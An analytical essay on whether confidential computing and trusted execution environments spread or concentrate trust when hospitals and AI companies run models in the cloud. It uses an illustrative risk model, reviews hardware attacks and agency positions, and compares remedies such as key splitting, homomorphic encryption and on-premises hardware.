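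*Move fast, make shit*, by a Google engineer, agrees that customers still have to trust their host, because any system can be broken, especially by someone who has physical access and decides which machine runs each job.

A hospital that uses confidential computing needs to trust the cloud provider's individual staff less, but it still has to trust the company. This is a real gain, because the hospital can assess the company's incentives and reputation but has no way to vet each employee with privileged access.

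### Premise 2: more trust in the chip maker and the verifier

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) says in *Technology brief* that confidential computing adds a dependency on the TEE vendor. Elastisys (2023), in a post that the Kubernetes foundation CNCF republished, sums this up as "Don't trust the cloud, trust the hardware manufacturer," then asks whether customers can trust the manufacturer.

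But the hospital already trusted Intel. An ordinary virtual machine also runs on a processor that handles every value unencrypted, under firmware that Intel wrote. Shadhin WiFi's *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*, a repost of a Register article, quotes the security researcher Francillon on Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's chips with its own firmware. Francillon says it could probably serve as a back door, as could a server's management controller and many other kinds of firmware. That applies whether or not the customer uses a TEE.

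Confidential computing makes users depend on Intel's keys and on what Intel publishes. Previously, they only needed Intel to make a processor that computes correctly and contains no back door. Now Intel must also keep its certification keys secret, revoke stolen ones and publish accurate reference values. A thief with an attestation key can harm a hospital only if it relies on attestation, but without a TEE, the hospital would have had no protection from its host anyway.

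Customers don't have to trust an outside verifier. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025) says that either a third party or the user can run the attestation service. Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), still left open who should run such services in *CCC Outlook for 2026* (Bursell, 2026), with candidates including banks, governments, regulators and chip makers. A customer can also turn on a confidential virtual machine without verifying anything, which the CCC calls level 1 of three. This adds no verifier to trust but gives up the benefits of attestation.

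### Premise 3: few suppliers

There are few chip makers, but the comparison with "many hosts" is weak. AWS, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the cloud market in 2025, and the hosts inside each cloud share a hypervisor, an administration system and staff. Most customers were therefore already relying on one of a few companies before they used TEEs.

Whether a TEE concentrates trust depends on what the user would otherwise do. Hartnell and Battaglia (2024), in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, write that a single TEE "concentrates trust in one hardware instance and its manufacturer". They are discussing organisations that make decisions by voting on a blockchain, which could instead have five separate operators run the same calculation and accept the result only if three agree. One TEE does concentrate trust compared with that arrangement. The hospital would otherwise use an unprotected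 server in the same cloud, where trust is no less concentrated.

Having few suppliers can also be an advantage. Singh and colleagues accept that cloud companies, with their greater resources, are often better placed to handle security than customers who run their own systems. Researchers can also study three or four chip designs far more closely than thirty.

### Premise 4: one failure, many victims

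Singh and colleagues compare a fault in a widely sold TEE to Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws announced in 2018 that affected a large share of the world's computers. They add that a cloud company could put all its customers at risk by misconfiguring its TEE service.

But a shared flaw does not by itself breach every system that has it. An attacker who used Fabricked, for example, still had to control the hypervisor and motherboard firmware of the hospital's own server. When a TEE fails, its users still have the cloud provider's staff rules, software and locks, which also protect ordinary virtual machines. They are no worse off than before unless they trusted the TEE with data they would otherwise have kept in-house.

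Most of the flaws that attackers can exploit without any other access are in the software inside the TEE. At NEAR AI, an outsider got in through a popular serving program, and other services that run the same program with the same settings could be breached the same way. But that program would be just as dangerous on an ordinary server, so the breach is weak evidence that TEEs concentrate risk.

The fourth premise is therefore true of exposure to a flaw, but much less certain of actual loss. The amount of risk can also change, although the word "moves" in the conclusion suggests that it stays the same. A small model helps to separate the amount of risk from its concentration.

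### A model with a thousand hosts

Suppose a thousand hosts each hold a thousandth of the customers' data. Each host has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything on it, and the breaches are independent. TEEs cut that chance to 0.1% but add a 0.5% chance per year of a common failure, such as a stolen root key, that exposes the data on all thousand hosts. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

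Let *h* be the yearly chance of a breach at any one host and *c* the chance of a common failure. The expected loss, meaning the average share of all data exposed in a year, is

*L* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Everything leaks with probability *c*, and otherwise an average share *h* leaks, so the expected share that leaks is *L* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*h*. Without trusted execution environments (TEEs), *c* is practically zero and *h* is 1%, so *L* is 1%. With TEEs, *c* is 0.5% and *h* is 0.1%, which lowers *L* to about 0.6%.

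| | Without TEEs | With TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the data exposed in a year | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chance that one particular hospital's data leak in a year | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chance that everyone's data leak in a year | Almost none | 0.5% |
| Chance that everyone's data leak at least once in ten years | Almost none | 4.9% |

Without TEEs, the number of hosts that leak in a year is between 5 and 15 about nine times out of ten, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. With TEEs, a typical year has at most one leak, but about once in 200 years everything leaks at once.

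TEEs reduce customers' average data loss only if a common failure is rare enough. With *L* at 1% and *h* at 0.1%, the break-even chance of a common failure, *c*, is 0.9%. Above that, customers lose more data on average with TEEs than without them.

A hospital that cares only about its own patients should accept this trade. Its own risk falls from 1% to 0.6%, and its patients are unaffected by whether 999 other hosts leak on the same day. A health minister or an insurer may see it differently, because a total loss could overwhelm the people who have to investigate it, warn the patients and pay compensation.

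Suppose a record exposed in a common failure does *w* times the harm of one exposed in an isolated breach. In this model, TEEs reduce the expected harm only if *w* is below about 1.8. For a foreign intelligence service that wants to search a whole population's records, a complete set is probably worth more than twice the sum of its parts. The opposite may be true for a fraud gang, which can exploit only so many stolen identities.

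### Changing the assumptions

The basic model makes TEEs look worse than they are in some ways and better in others. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Expected loss without TEEs | Expected loss with TEEs | Yearly chance of total loss without TEEs | Yearly chance of total loss with TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | Almost none | 0.5% |
| Common failures were possible before TEEs | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
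| Only one common failure in five benefits someone who also controls the hosts or their traffic | 1.0% | 0.2% | Almost none | 0.1% |
| TEEs only halve the ordinary breaches | 1.0% | 1.0% | Almost none | 0.5% |
| Customers entrust twice as much data to the hosts | 1.0% | 1.2% of the original amount | Almost none | 0.5%, of twice the data |

In the second row, the thousand cloud hosts no longer fail independently. Even without TEEs, customers face an assumed 0.1% chance of a disastrous processor flaw and an assumed 0.3% chance that someone takes over the cloud's central administration and reads every host's memory. TEEs don't change the risk of a processor flaw, which is already included in the 0.5%, but they cut the risk from central administration from 0.3% to 0.03%. The chance of total loss then rises by about a third, from 0.40% to 0.53%, rather than rising from almost nothing. Much of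 the concentration that critics attribute to TEEs already existed in the cloud.

The fourth row tests the assumption, favourable to TEEs, that they cut ordinary breaches tenfold. This is plausible if most breaches come from administrators or intruders who read a host's memory, but a TEE doesn't prevent breaches caused by weak passwords, faulty serving software or a forgotten log. If such faults cause half of the breaches, there is no gain on average, and only the added chance of a total loss remains. The hospital can estimate this share from how its own past incidents, and those of similar organisations, began.

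### When the attack needs two parties

The third row has the largest effect in favour of TEEs. Someone who steals Intel's root key can forge a report for a machine that doesn't exist, but to receive patient records they also need control of a host or of the traffic to it. In the four cases out of five where the thief has neither, customers have only ordinary security for the year, with a 1% chance of a breach per host.

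ANSSI includes the same condition in its simplified description of confidential computing, where the customer does not need to trust the cloud "assuming it does not collude with the Manufacturer". The Swiss centre considers such collusion possible in theory but extremely difficult to carry out, let alone keep secret.

That judgement holds up well for a chip maker acting alone or a thief who has only a key, but poorly for the cloud provider. The Swiss brief dates from May 2025, before researchers used interposers to extract attestation keys without help from Intel or AMD. A cloud provider has thousands of machines to try this on and also controls the traffic, so with one extracted key it can carry out both parts of the attack itself.

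Sometimes one company holds both positions by design, as AWS does with Nitro, so Nitro customers get no benefit from the third row. A government could also try to combine the two positions by legal order. The German authorities write that the technology does not have the promised effect if an operator must let a third party reach the hardware, or must hand over or replace keys and certificates.

Collusion is also hard to keep secret, and *Move fast, make shit* argues that this matters more than any absolute barrier. On this view, confidential computing leaves a well-meaning host unable to comply with a "blind subpoena", a demand that the customer never hears about. Signed releases, like a public release log, make a special build for one customer stand out, and publishing them a couple of weeks before installation gives researchers time to compare versions. The paper also suggests that a host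 forced to install a back door everywhere could make its service so slow that customers would notice.

That last idea depends on the host taking a risk and the government failing to notice, but the others make secret access harder in a way the expected loss doesn't capture. They work only against attacks that change the software, so they don't work against an interposer on the memory wiring, which leaves every measurement unchanged.

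### More data in the same place

Singh and colleagues describe a feedback loop that weakens the case for TEEs. The guarantees TEEs offer persuade cautious organisations to move sensitive data to the cloud. If TEEs then become accepted as best practice, the largest providers can most easily meet that standard because they have the expertise and can absorb the cost. That draws in more customers and gives the providers more power over which services may run and on what terms, including services that compete with their own products.

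In the model, the amount of data has to grow by only about two-thirds to cancel the benefit. With more growth than that, customers together lose more data in an average year than they did before TEEs, even though each record in the cloud is safer.

This comparison covers only risks in the cloud and leaves out the risk the extra data faced where it was stored before. If a hospital's own server room had a 2% yearly chance of a breach, moving the records to a TEE with a 0.6% chance makes them safer. If the hospital kept them on a machine with no network connection, the move probably makes them less safe. In every case, the loop increases the number of hospitals that a single failure can affect.

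The industry has already said it plans part of the loop. Bursell wrote in January 2026 that the Consortium was setting up a group to work with regulators and standards bodies so that they would note, recommend or even mandate confidential computing. A mandate would protect customers who would never have asked for a TEE, but it would also make it harder for small hosts to stay in the market if they lack suitable processors or the staff to run attestation.

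Legal risk can move too. The Swiss brief says that a cloud provider that cannot reach the data or the code is not responsible if someone compromises them. But according to Singh and colleagues, a provider that stores encrypted personal data still has duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if it has no key and doesn't know that the data are personal. However, the hospital has the main responsibility, and the provider can use the TEE as evidence that a leak began elsewhere. Singh and colleagues conclude that many of the benefits of a product sold to customers, often at a premium, go to the provider.

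The hospital may then struggle to show what happened. The Consortium's strictest level, level 3, ties secrets to a particular application and removes remote log-in from the virtual machine. It also restricts logging, so there may be little record of an attack that attestation missed. The hospital's contract should therefore state who must investigate a suspected leak and what evidence each side must keep.

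### Who is right, and for which user

The industry's case rests on what it calls the "trust gap" between a model's owner and the company that hosts the model. Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), a submission to the British government about AI infrastructure, argues that contracts and certificates cannot close this gap because they give the owner no proof of what is happening on the server. The argument is right for an AI company that fears a rogue administrator.

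The submission goes too far when it says that the threat model must assume the infrastructure is untrusted. The Consortium's guide, published three months later, relies partly on the data centre's operator for physical security. The submission also asks for research on a unified "root of trust" for British AI, through attestation reports in a standard format across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. A common format would make it easier to change supplier, but a single root key would create the common failure described in the model. The British government should therefore specify which of the two it is funding.

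Engineers who work with confidential computing tend to defend it more modestly. Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but describes a list of vulnerabilities that grows every year, attestation that does not work at scale, and a hardware root of trust with a limited shelf life. An earlier Unmitigated Risk post describes the benefit as a shift from asserted trust to verifiable trust. A certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, could let outsiders check the software it runs instead of relying on an annual audit. The messaging service Signal uses SGX enclaves to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts without exposing the contacts to its own servers.

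This case is strongest for a provider that wants to be honest and to prove it. Signal, for example, has little reason to attack its own enclaves with an interposer, but it does have reason to protect itself against intruders, careless employees and demands for data, and a TEE helps with all three. The engineers mostly don't claim to have solved the problem of a provider that intends to cheat.

The security and data protection agencies all recommend the technology, for somewhat different reasons. The Swiss centre sees no technical reason not to use it and wants it adopted for critical applications wherever that is affordable. ANSSI and the German authorities recommend it as one more layer of defence, useful against other tenants and individual insiders, but they disagree with the Swiss about hostile providers. The Germans took the operator's physical access more seriously, and later events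 have supported their judgment. They were not responding to new evidence, since their resolution appeared only a month after the Swiss brief and before the interposer attacks of late 2025.

Sovereignty critics raise the question of national control. theCUBE Research calls confidential computing good engineering against a real threat, and objects only when sellers present it as providing national control, which is a separate question from secrecy. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), a report from the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, judges that American companies' "sovereign clouds" fail to address European concerns about both confidentiality and continuity of service. According to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, the European cloud association CISPE made a similar complaint about the German security agency's criteria for cloud autonomy, saying they offer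 no protection from American law and cement dependence on large technology companies. CISPE represents cloud providers that compete with those companies.

The critics are right about continuity, because no TEE can keep a service running after its supplier withdraws. Their case on secrecy is weaker than it sounds. European sovereign clouds also run on American processors, as The Register's article points out, so changing hosts doesn't end the dependence on the chip maker. It does put the host and the chip maker under different governments, which makes collusion harder to arrange. For a customer who fears an American court, a European host with TEEs may therefore work better than either measure alone. Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023), a European project for building such clouds, likewise says that confidential computing, if implemented well, strengthens the sovereignty of the services built on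 it.

Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different users, each with a different alternative to the TEE.

| User | What the user would do without a TEE | Main effect of the TEE | Whose view fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital that already uses a cloud and trusts the company | Use the same cloud unprotected | Removes much of the risk from rogue staff, intruders and other tenants | The security agencies |
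| An AI company that rents servers for its model | Leave the weights readable on the same servers | Protects against administrators, but not against a host willing to attack its own hardware | The Consortium, with the engineers' reservations |
| A hospital that runs its own well-guarded servers | Stay there | Makes a move to the cloud look safer, and adds the hospital to a larger group that can fail together | Singh and colleagues |
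| A ministry that fears a foreign government | Use a domestic provider | Adds a barrier to secret access, but none to a cut-off | The sovereignty critics |

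## Ways to spread the trust, and what each costs

A hospital can reduce its dependence on most of the control points behind its AI service, but no remedy covers all of them. Most remedies cost money or slow the service, and several require the hospital to trust someone new.

### Splitting a key between chip makers

Splitting a key weakens two control points, the chip makers' root keys and the key-management service, because one supplier's failure no longer exposes the whole key. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives one point on it to each of three TEEs from different makers: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point doesn't, because many lines with different starting values pass through it. Real systems do this arithmetic with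 remainders of very large numbers, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

If each maker's TEE fails with probability *p* in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.03%. The owner can also split the key so that all three shares are needed, which protects better against theft but is less reliable. The downtime column assumes each maker's service works 99.9% of the time.

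| Arrangement | Yearly chance of exposure if failures are independent | The same, plus a 0.2% chance of a flaw shared by Intel and AMD | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TEE holds the whole key | 1% | 1.2% | 9 hours |
| Any two of three shares restore it | 0.03% | 0.23% | Under 2 minutes |
| All three shares are necessary | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 26 hours |

Signal uses the strictest arrangement. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user who loses a phone can recover a secret key with a PIN. Signal splits the key between SGX on Microsoft's cloud, SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's, so an attacker has to break all three at about the same time. The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second. By mid-2024, Signal had deployed part of the system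 to millions of users. An outage at one cloud blocks recovery, but this affects only people who have just lost their phones, because everyone else still has a copy of the key.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for Intel and AMD. Both encrypt server memory deterministically, which makes repeated values visible. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks exploited this property and together broke SGX and SEV-SNP. The later TEE.fail attack did the same to both companies' newer chips. Even a 0.2% yearly chance of such a shared flaw, an invented figure, would make the two-of-three arrangement nearly eight times riskier than if flaws were independent.

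Signal's system should hold up better than that, because its third share is in Nitro and an attacker with an interposer would have to get into several companies' buildings. But the same Signal program runs in all three places, so a fault in it could expose every share. The three cloud companies are also all American, so the US government could approach each of them.

A patient attacker could collect shares one at a time. In *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the servers regularly replace their shares without changing the secret, so an old share can't be combined with a new one to recover it. The servers also vote to expel any machine whose chip maker has revoked its attestation. The prototype runs on SGX, TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Xu and colleagues assume that each type of TEE needs its own exploit. That is hard to accept for SGX and TDX, because Intel makes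 both and an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestation reports.

Key splitting stops helping once one machine has to use the key. Suppose the AI company splits the key to its model weights between three key-release services. To run the model, a TEE on an Intel server must collect enough shares to decrypt the weights, so an attacker who breaks that TEE gets both the key and the weights. The attacker may not need to attack the server at all. If all three services check the same Intel attestation report, they will all accept one forged with a stolen attestation key. Signal avoids this problem because the user's own phone puts the key back together.

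*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding machines helps correctness but hurts secrecy. If five operators run the same job on patient records, one honest operator is enough to reveal a wrong answer, but all five see the records and any one of them can leak them.

### Checking reports and holding keys outside the cloud

A hospital can take two control points away from the cloud provider and the chip makers by using an independent verifier or running its own key-release service. Customers can already use these tools without new hardware.

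*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) compares two ways to avoid relying on a single outside verifier. In one, the user's computer checks the TEE's attestation report when it connects. Web browsers could not do this, so each user had to install a local program. In the other, the TEE publishes its report and public key on a blockchain, where shared code checks the report and anyone can repeat the check. Users need no special program, but publishing takes time, may reveal who uses which service, and makes it harder to withdraw a key.

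The hospital's main cost is staff who can keep the key service running and update the reference values. The remedy does not protect against reports forged with stolen attestation keys.

The hospital can share control of application signing similarly. Its key service could require two signatures on each new version of the AI company's program, one from the company and one from an auditor. This would stop a dishonest employee at the company from approving a harmful version alone. But urgent security fixes would have to wait for the auditor unless the company and auditor agree on a faster procedure beforehand.

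### Tying a report to a known building

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a way to confirm that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular company's data centre. They combine the processor's report with evidence from the server's TPM, whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Control of an Intel processor in a garage is then no longer enough to pass as a cloud server. On a rented physical server, the method works as follows:

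1. As the server starts, the processor records hashes of the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for the key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its TDX report.
4. The client checks both sets of signatures, the hash of the key, and whether the two accounts of what the virtual machine loaded agree.

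An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and forward its TPM requests to a cloud server running the approved software. That software would not respond to requests from an outside machine, and if the attacker alters it, the signing key stops working.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's TDX servers and report little added delay. Their security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but the interposer attacks have made forgery possible. The client should therefore also compare the chip's identifier with a list of the provider's machines. The method gives weaker assurance on an ordinary rented virtual machine, where the provider runs the virtual TPM. It does not yet work with SEV-SNP, whose reports lack the measurements of later boot stages that step 4 needs.

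The TPM's certificate often names the cloud region as well. A German hospital could use it as signed evidence that its server is in Frankfurt, which the processor's report cannot provide. The hospital would still have to trust the provider to name the correct region.

The provider becomes a second root of trust, and someone has to decide which providers' certificates to accept. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is persuasive for theft, but it does not cover a provider acting under a court order.

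An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, offers small hosts another route, in which human witnesses confirm that a given provider controls a given processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that checking processors one by one does not scale, and notes that nobody could yet search the alliance's public register. Intel's planned ownership signature would scale better. It would also help after a key theft, because resetting the processor gives it a new identifier, which makes the old signature useless to the thief. Both routes create a new gatekeeper who decides which hosts count as safe.

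### Open designs for the root of trust

Open hardware weakens the chip makers' control over firmware and root keys by letting outsiders study the circuits. Three projects cover different parts of a server:

- **OpenTitan** is a complete design for a separate security chip, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC lead. It has reached commercial production.
- **Caliptra** is a smaller block that chip makers build into their own processors and GPUs. It holds the chip's identity and measures the first firmware to run. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022.
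- **Keystone** is a framework for building TEEs on RISC-V, a processor architecture that anyone may use.

Publishing processor designs helps security research. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, note that researchers have to reverse-engineer proprietary processors to study their security features, whereas RISC-V's designers publish theirs. Keystone is the least ready of the three for a hospital, since none of the large clouds' confidential services uses it. Developers are also still adding basic functions to it. For example, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Keyfort, an extension that gives Keystone a secure clock and lets enclaves move safely to new software and new devices.

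An open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it. An auditor can compile published source code and compare its hash with a measurement, but nobody can hash a chip. The factory could have altered a circuit, or copied the secret keys while installing them. An open design also does not change who signs the firmware, so a processor with Caliptra inside still accepts whatever its maker has approved.

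Researchers are working on both problems. One method, IRIS, inspects a finished chip without destroying it. Another replaces the stored key with one that the chip regenerates from tiny variations in its manufacture, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes these as programmes that take several years and several million dollars, with the key-generating chip alone taking four years.

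According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for the highest of RAND's five levels, NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips still depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. The standard calls for accelerators with their own root of trust and tamper protection. It cites a research design, Ascend-CC, that removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. Buyers have to press for such features while a chip is still being designed, because adding them takes years. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth in importance among AI security projects.

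### Memory encryption that detects old data

Better memory encryption would reduce the control that comes with physical custody of the servers. It is the most direct defense against the interposer attacks, but existing servers cannot get it through an update.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes all three interposer attacks of 2025 to deterministic encryption and says that probabilistic encryption resists them. With probabilistic encryption, the processor mixes a fresh random number into each write, so equal values no longer give equal ciphertexts. This would defeat a device that only records traffic, but not DDRop, because memory that misses a write still holds the old ciphertext and its random number, which the processor decrypts without detecting that they are out of date. Detecting the missed write requires a counter that the attacker cannot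 turn back.

The original SGX kept such counters in a tree, with its root on the chip. For a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, the first level of counters fills eight gigabytes. Each higher level is an eighth of the size of the one below, so the whole tree takes about 9.1 gigabytes, or 14% extra memory. The tree has nine levels in memory below its root, so in the worst case one read from memory becomes ten. Keeping the top four levels in the processor's cache takes about 300 kilobytes and still leaves up to five extra reads.

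Programs that access memory in a scattered order would slow down most. AI inference might slow down less, because the weights are in the GPU's own memory most of the time and the tree would slow only the processor's side. No current server processor offers this protection for a whole virtual machine, so its effect on a language model's speed is unknown.

Software can provide freshness for small amounts of data. To stop an attacker from resetting the count of wrong PIN guesses, Signal's system copies the data to several servers in each cloud, and the servers must agree on every change. Connell and colleagues show that this stays safe even if an attacker with physical access restores old memory on two servers at once. The method suits Signal, which stores 185 bytes per user on each server, but not a model with gigabytes of changing data.

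### Computing on data that the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server process a prompt without decrypting it, so a compromised chip or a hostile host can steal only ciphertext. Most control points on the server therefore no longer threaten the prompt's secrecy. The obstacle to using it is speed, although that has improved quickly.

In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model with eight billion parameters took about six minutes to read a short encrypted prompt. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to a minute and a half on the same type of GPU, using another team's way of arranging the encrypted data. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) measured the next step, writing the answer.

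| System | Hardware | Task for Llama-3-8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 366 seconds |
| *TurboFHE* | One H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds |
| *TurboFHE* | Eight H100s | Read a 128-token prompt | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | GPU | Write one token | Under 100 seconds |
| Confidential GPU (estimate) | One H100 | Write one token | About 0.01 seconds |

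The estimate in the last row is based on how long the GPU takes to read the model from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 5 milliseconds. Doubling that to 10 milliseconds allows generously for the TEE and other delays. A 200-token summary of a patient's record would then take about two seconds in a TEE, compared with more than five hours under homomorphic encryption at 100 seconds per token.

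Smaller jobs are closer to being practical. *TurboFHE* ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model that can sort documents into categories, in 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. A hospital could use something similar to classify sensitive letters overnight.

The system that Fan and colleagues built protects the prompt only from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. It does not protect against a server that deliberately computes the wrong result. The server also holds the model's weights unencrypted, so an AI company that rents the server would still want a TEE to protect them.

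Multi-party computation replaces trust in one server with trust that several servers will not collude. Each server holds a random-looking share of every number. For example, two servers can hold 7 as 92 and 15, which add up to 107, and keep only the last two digits of the sum. Each server can add its own shares without contacting the others, but the servers must exchange messages to multiply. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that the time to run even tiny neural networks rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five, excluding network delay.

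Distance between the servers adds to this. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests a two-server system, with one GPU on each side, and assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds between distant sites. For illustration, if each of Llama's 32 layers needed ten exchanges, the servers would spend 1.3 seconds per token waiting. Each inference also uses up specially prepared keys, and making them takes time beyond what the user sees.

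Running multi-party computation inside TEEs from different makers would prevent any one machine from holding the whole prompt, which key splitting does not do. Xu and colleagues found that their system added less than 18% overhead to ordinary multi-party computation. For a large language model, though, ordinary multi-party computation already has a large overhead.

A cheaper compromise is to run part of the model locally. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) runs the first and last layers on the user's own GPU and sends only intermediate values to the cloud. An attacker who saw those values could still recover about 59% of the tokens with two local layers and 35% with eight, and both rates are far too high for patient records.

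### Running the model on one's own hardware

A hospital that runs the model in its own building takes the hypervisor, guest firmware and physical machine out of the cloud provider's control. It also no longer needs attestation to know which machine it is using. This is the most mature remedy, and the model runs at full speed. A TEE is still useful as a barrier against malware and the hospital's own administrators.

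The hospital becomes responsible for the guards, repairs and backup power that the cloud used to provide. It may also pay for idle machines. If a cloud keeps a GPU busy 60% of the time by sharing it between customers, and the hospital keeps its own busy only 15% of the time, the hospital needs four times as many GPUs for the same work.

The hospital may also have fewer models to choose from, because a developer has to either publish the weights or agree to install them in the hospital. A developer can keep some control by releasing the key to the weights only after attestation. The hospital still depends on the processor and GPU makers for firmware updates.

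For a small model, the hospital could do without the GPU and so would not have to trust NVIDIA. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested models with three and four billion parameters and found that an ordinary processor was 13 times slower than an unprotected GPU, and a TDX virtual machine 14 times slower. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from giving up the GPU, since TDX added less than a tenth to the processor's running time. The delay may be acceptable for reports that aren't needed until morning.

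### Certification and the right to leave

Certification weakens a supplier's control over information about its own product, because an independent laboratory can examine what customers cannot. No Common Criteria profile exists yet for confidential computing, which limits this benefit. Once one does, each certificate will cover only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, and each urgent fix will create a version the laboratory has not examined. Buyers should therefore not require a certified version so strictly that operators delay security updates.

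Portability rules weaken a cloud provider's power to withhold service. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a right to switch cloud providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. This helps the hospital move ordinary data, but it does not give the hospital a second cloud's reference values or move a key that it has sealed to the first cloud's virtual TPM.

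The technical differences are an obstacle too. Michaud and colleagues blame hardware vendors' incompatible designs for dividing the market, and survey software layers that let one program run on several kinds of TEE. They found that WebAssembly, a format for programs that run unchanged on different processors, supported the most features. But the layer becomes part of the trusted computing base. The study also excludes GPUs, so an AI company that has written its software for NVIDIA's CUDA would still have to adapt it to use another vendor's GPUs.

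A public hospital can ask for more in its purchasing terms than the law requires. It could insist on direct access to the processor's attestation report, keys it can move, firmware it can rebuild from source, and a yearly rehearsal of moving to another provider. Few suppliers could meet all of these terms today, so the hospital may get fewer bids and pay higher prices. Large buyers acting together would have a better chance of changing what cloud providers offer.

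### Which remedy works against whom

The table takes a rented confidential virtual machine as the starting point and shows what each remedy adds.

| Remedy | Rogue cloud administrator | Attacker with an interposer | Chip maker, or a thief with its keys | Government order to suppliers | Supplier that cuts off service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key split between chip makers | Protects stored keys | Protects stored keys | Protects stored keys | Helps if the suppliers answer to different governments | Worse if every share is necessary |
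| Own verifier and key service | Closes the route through the cloud's key service | No help | No help | Cloud cannot hand over the keys | Makes moving easier |
| Proof of a known data centre | Reveals altered host software on a rented physical server | Stops outsiders, not the cloud itself | Forger also needs the cloud's signature | No help | Worse, because fewer hosts qualify |
| Open root of trust | Makes flaws easier to find | No help by itself | Exposes a bad design, not an altered chip | Makes a back door in the design riskier | Another maker could build the design, given years |
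| Memory encryption with counters | Hides repeated values | Strong protection | No help | Blocks orders to tap the memory | No help |
| Homomorphic encryption | Protects prompts, not weights | Protects prompts, not weights | Protects prompts, not weights | Server has only ciphertext to hand over | No help |
| Multi-party computation | Works unless the parties collude | Works unless the attacker reaches enough servers | Works if the servers use different makers | Works if the parties answer to different governments | Worse if every party is necessary |
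| Own hardware | Removes the cloud's administrators | Depends on the owner's guards | No help | Order must go to the owner or the chip maker | Strong against the cloud, weaker against the chip maker |
| Certification and portability rules | Outside check on the design | Outside check, if the tests include it | Little help | Little help | Makes moving easier |
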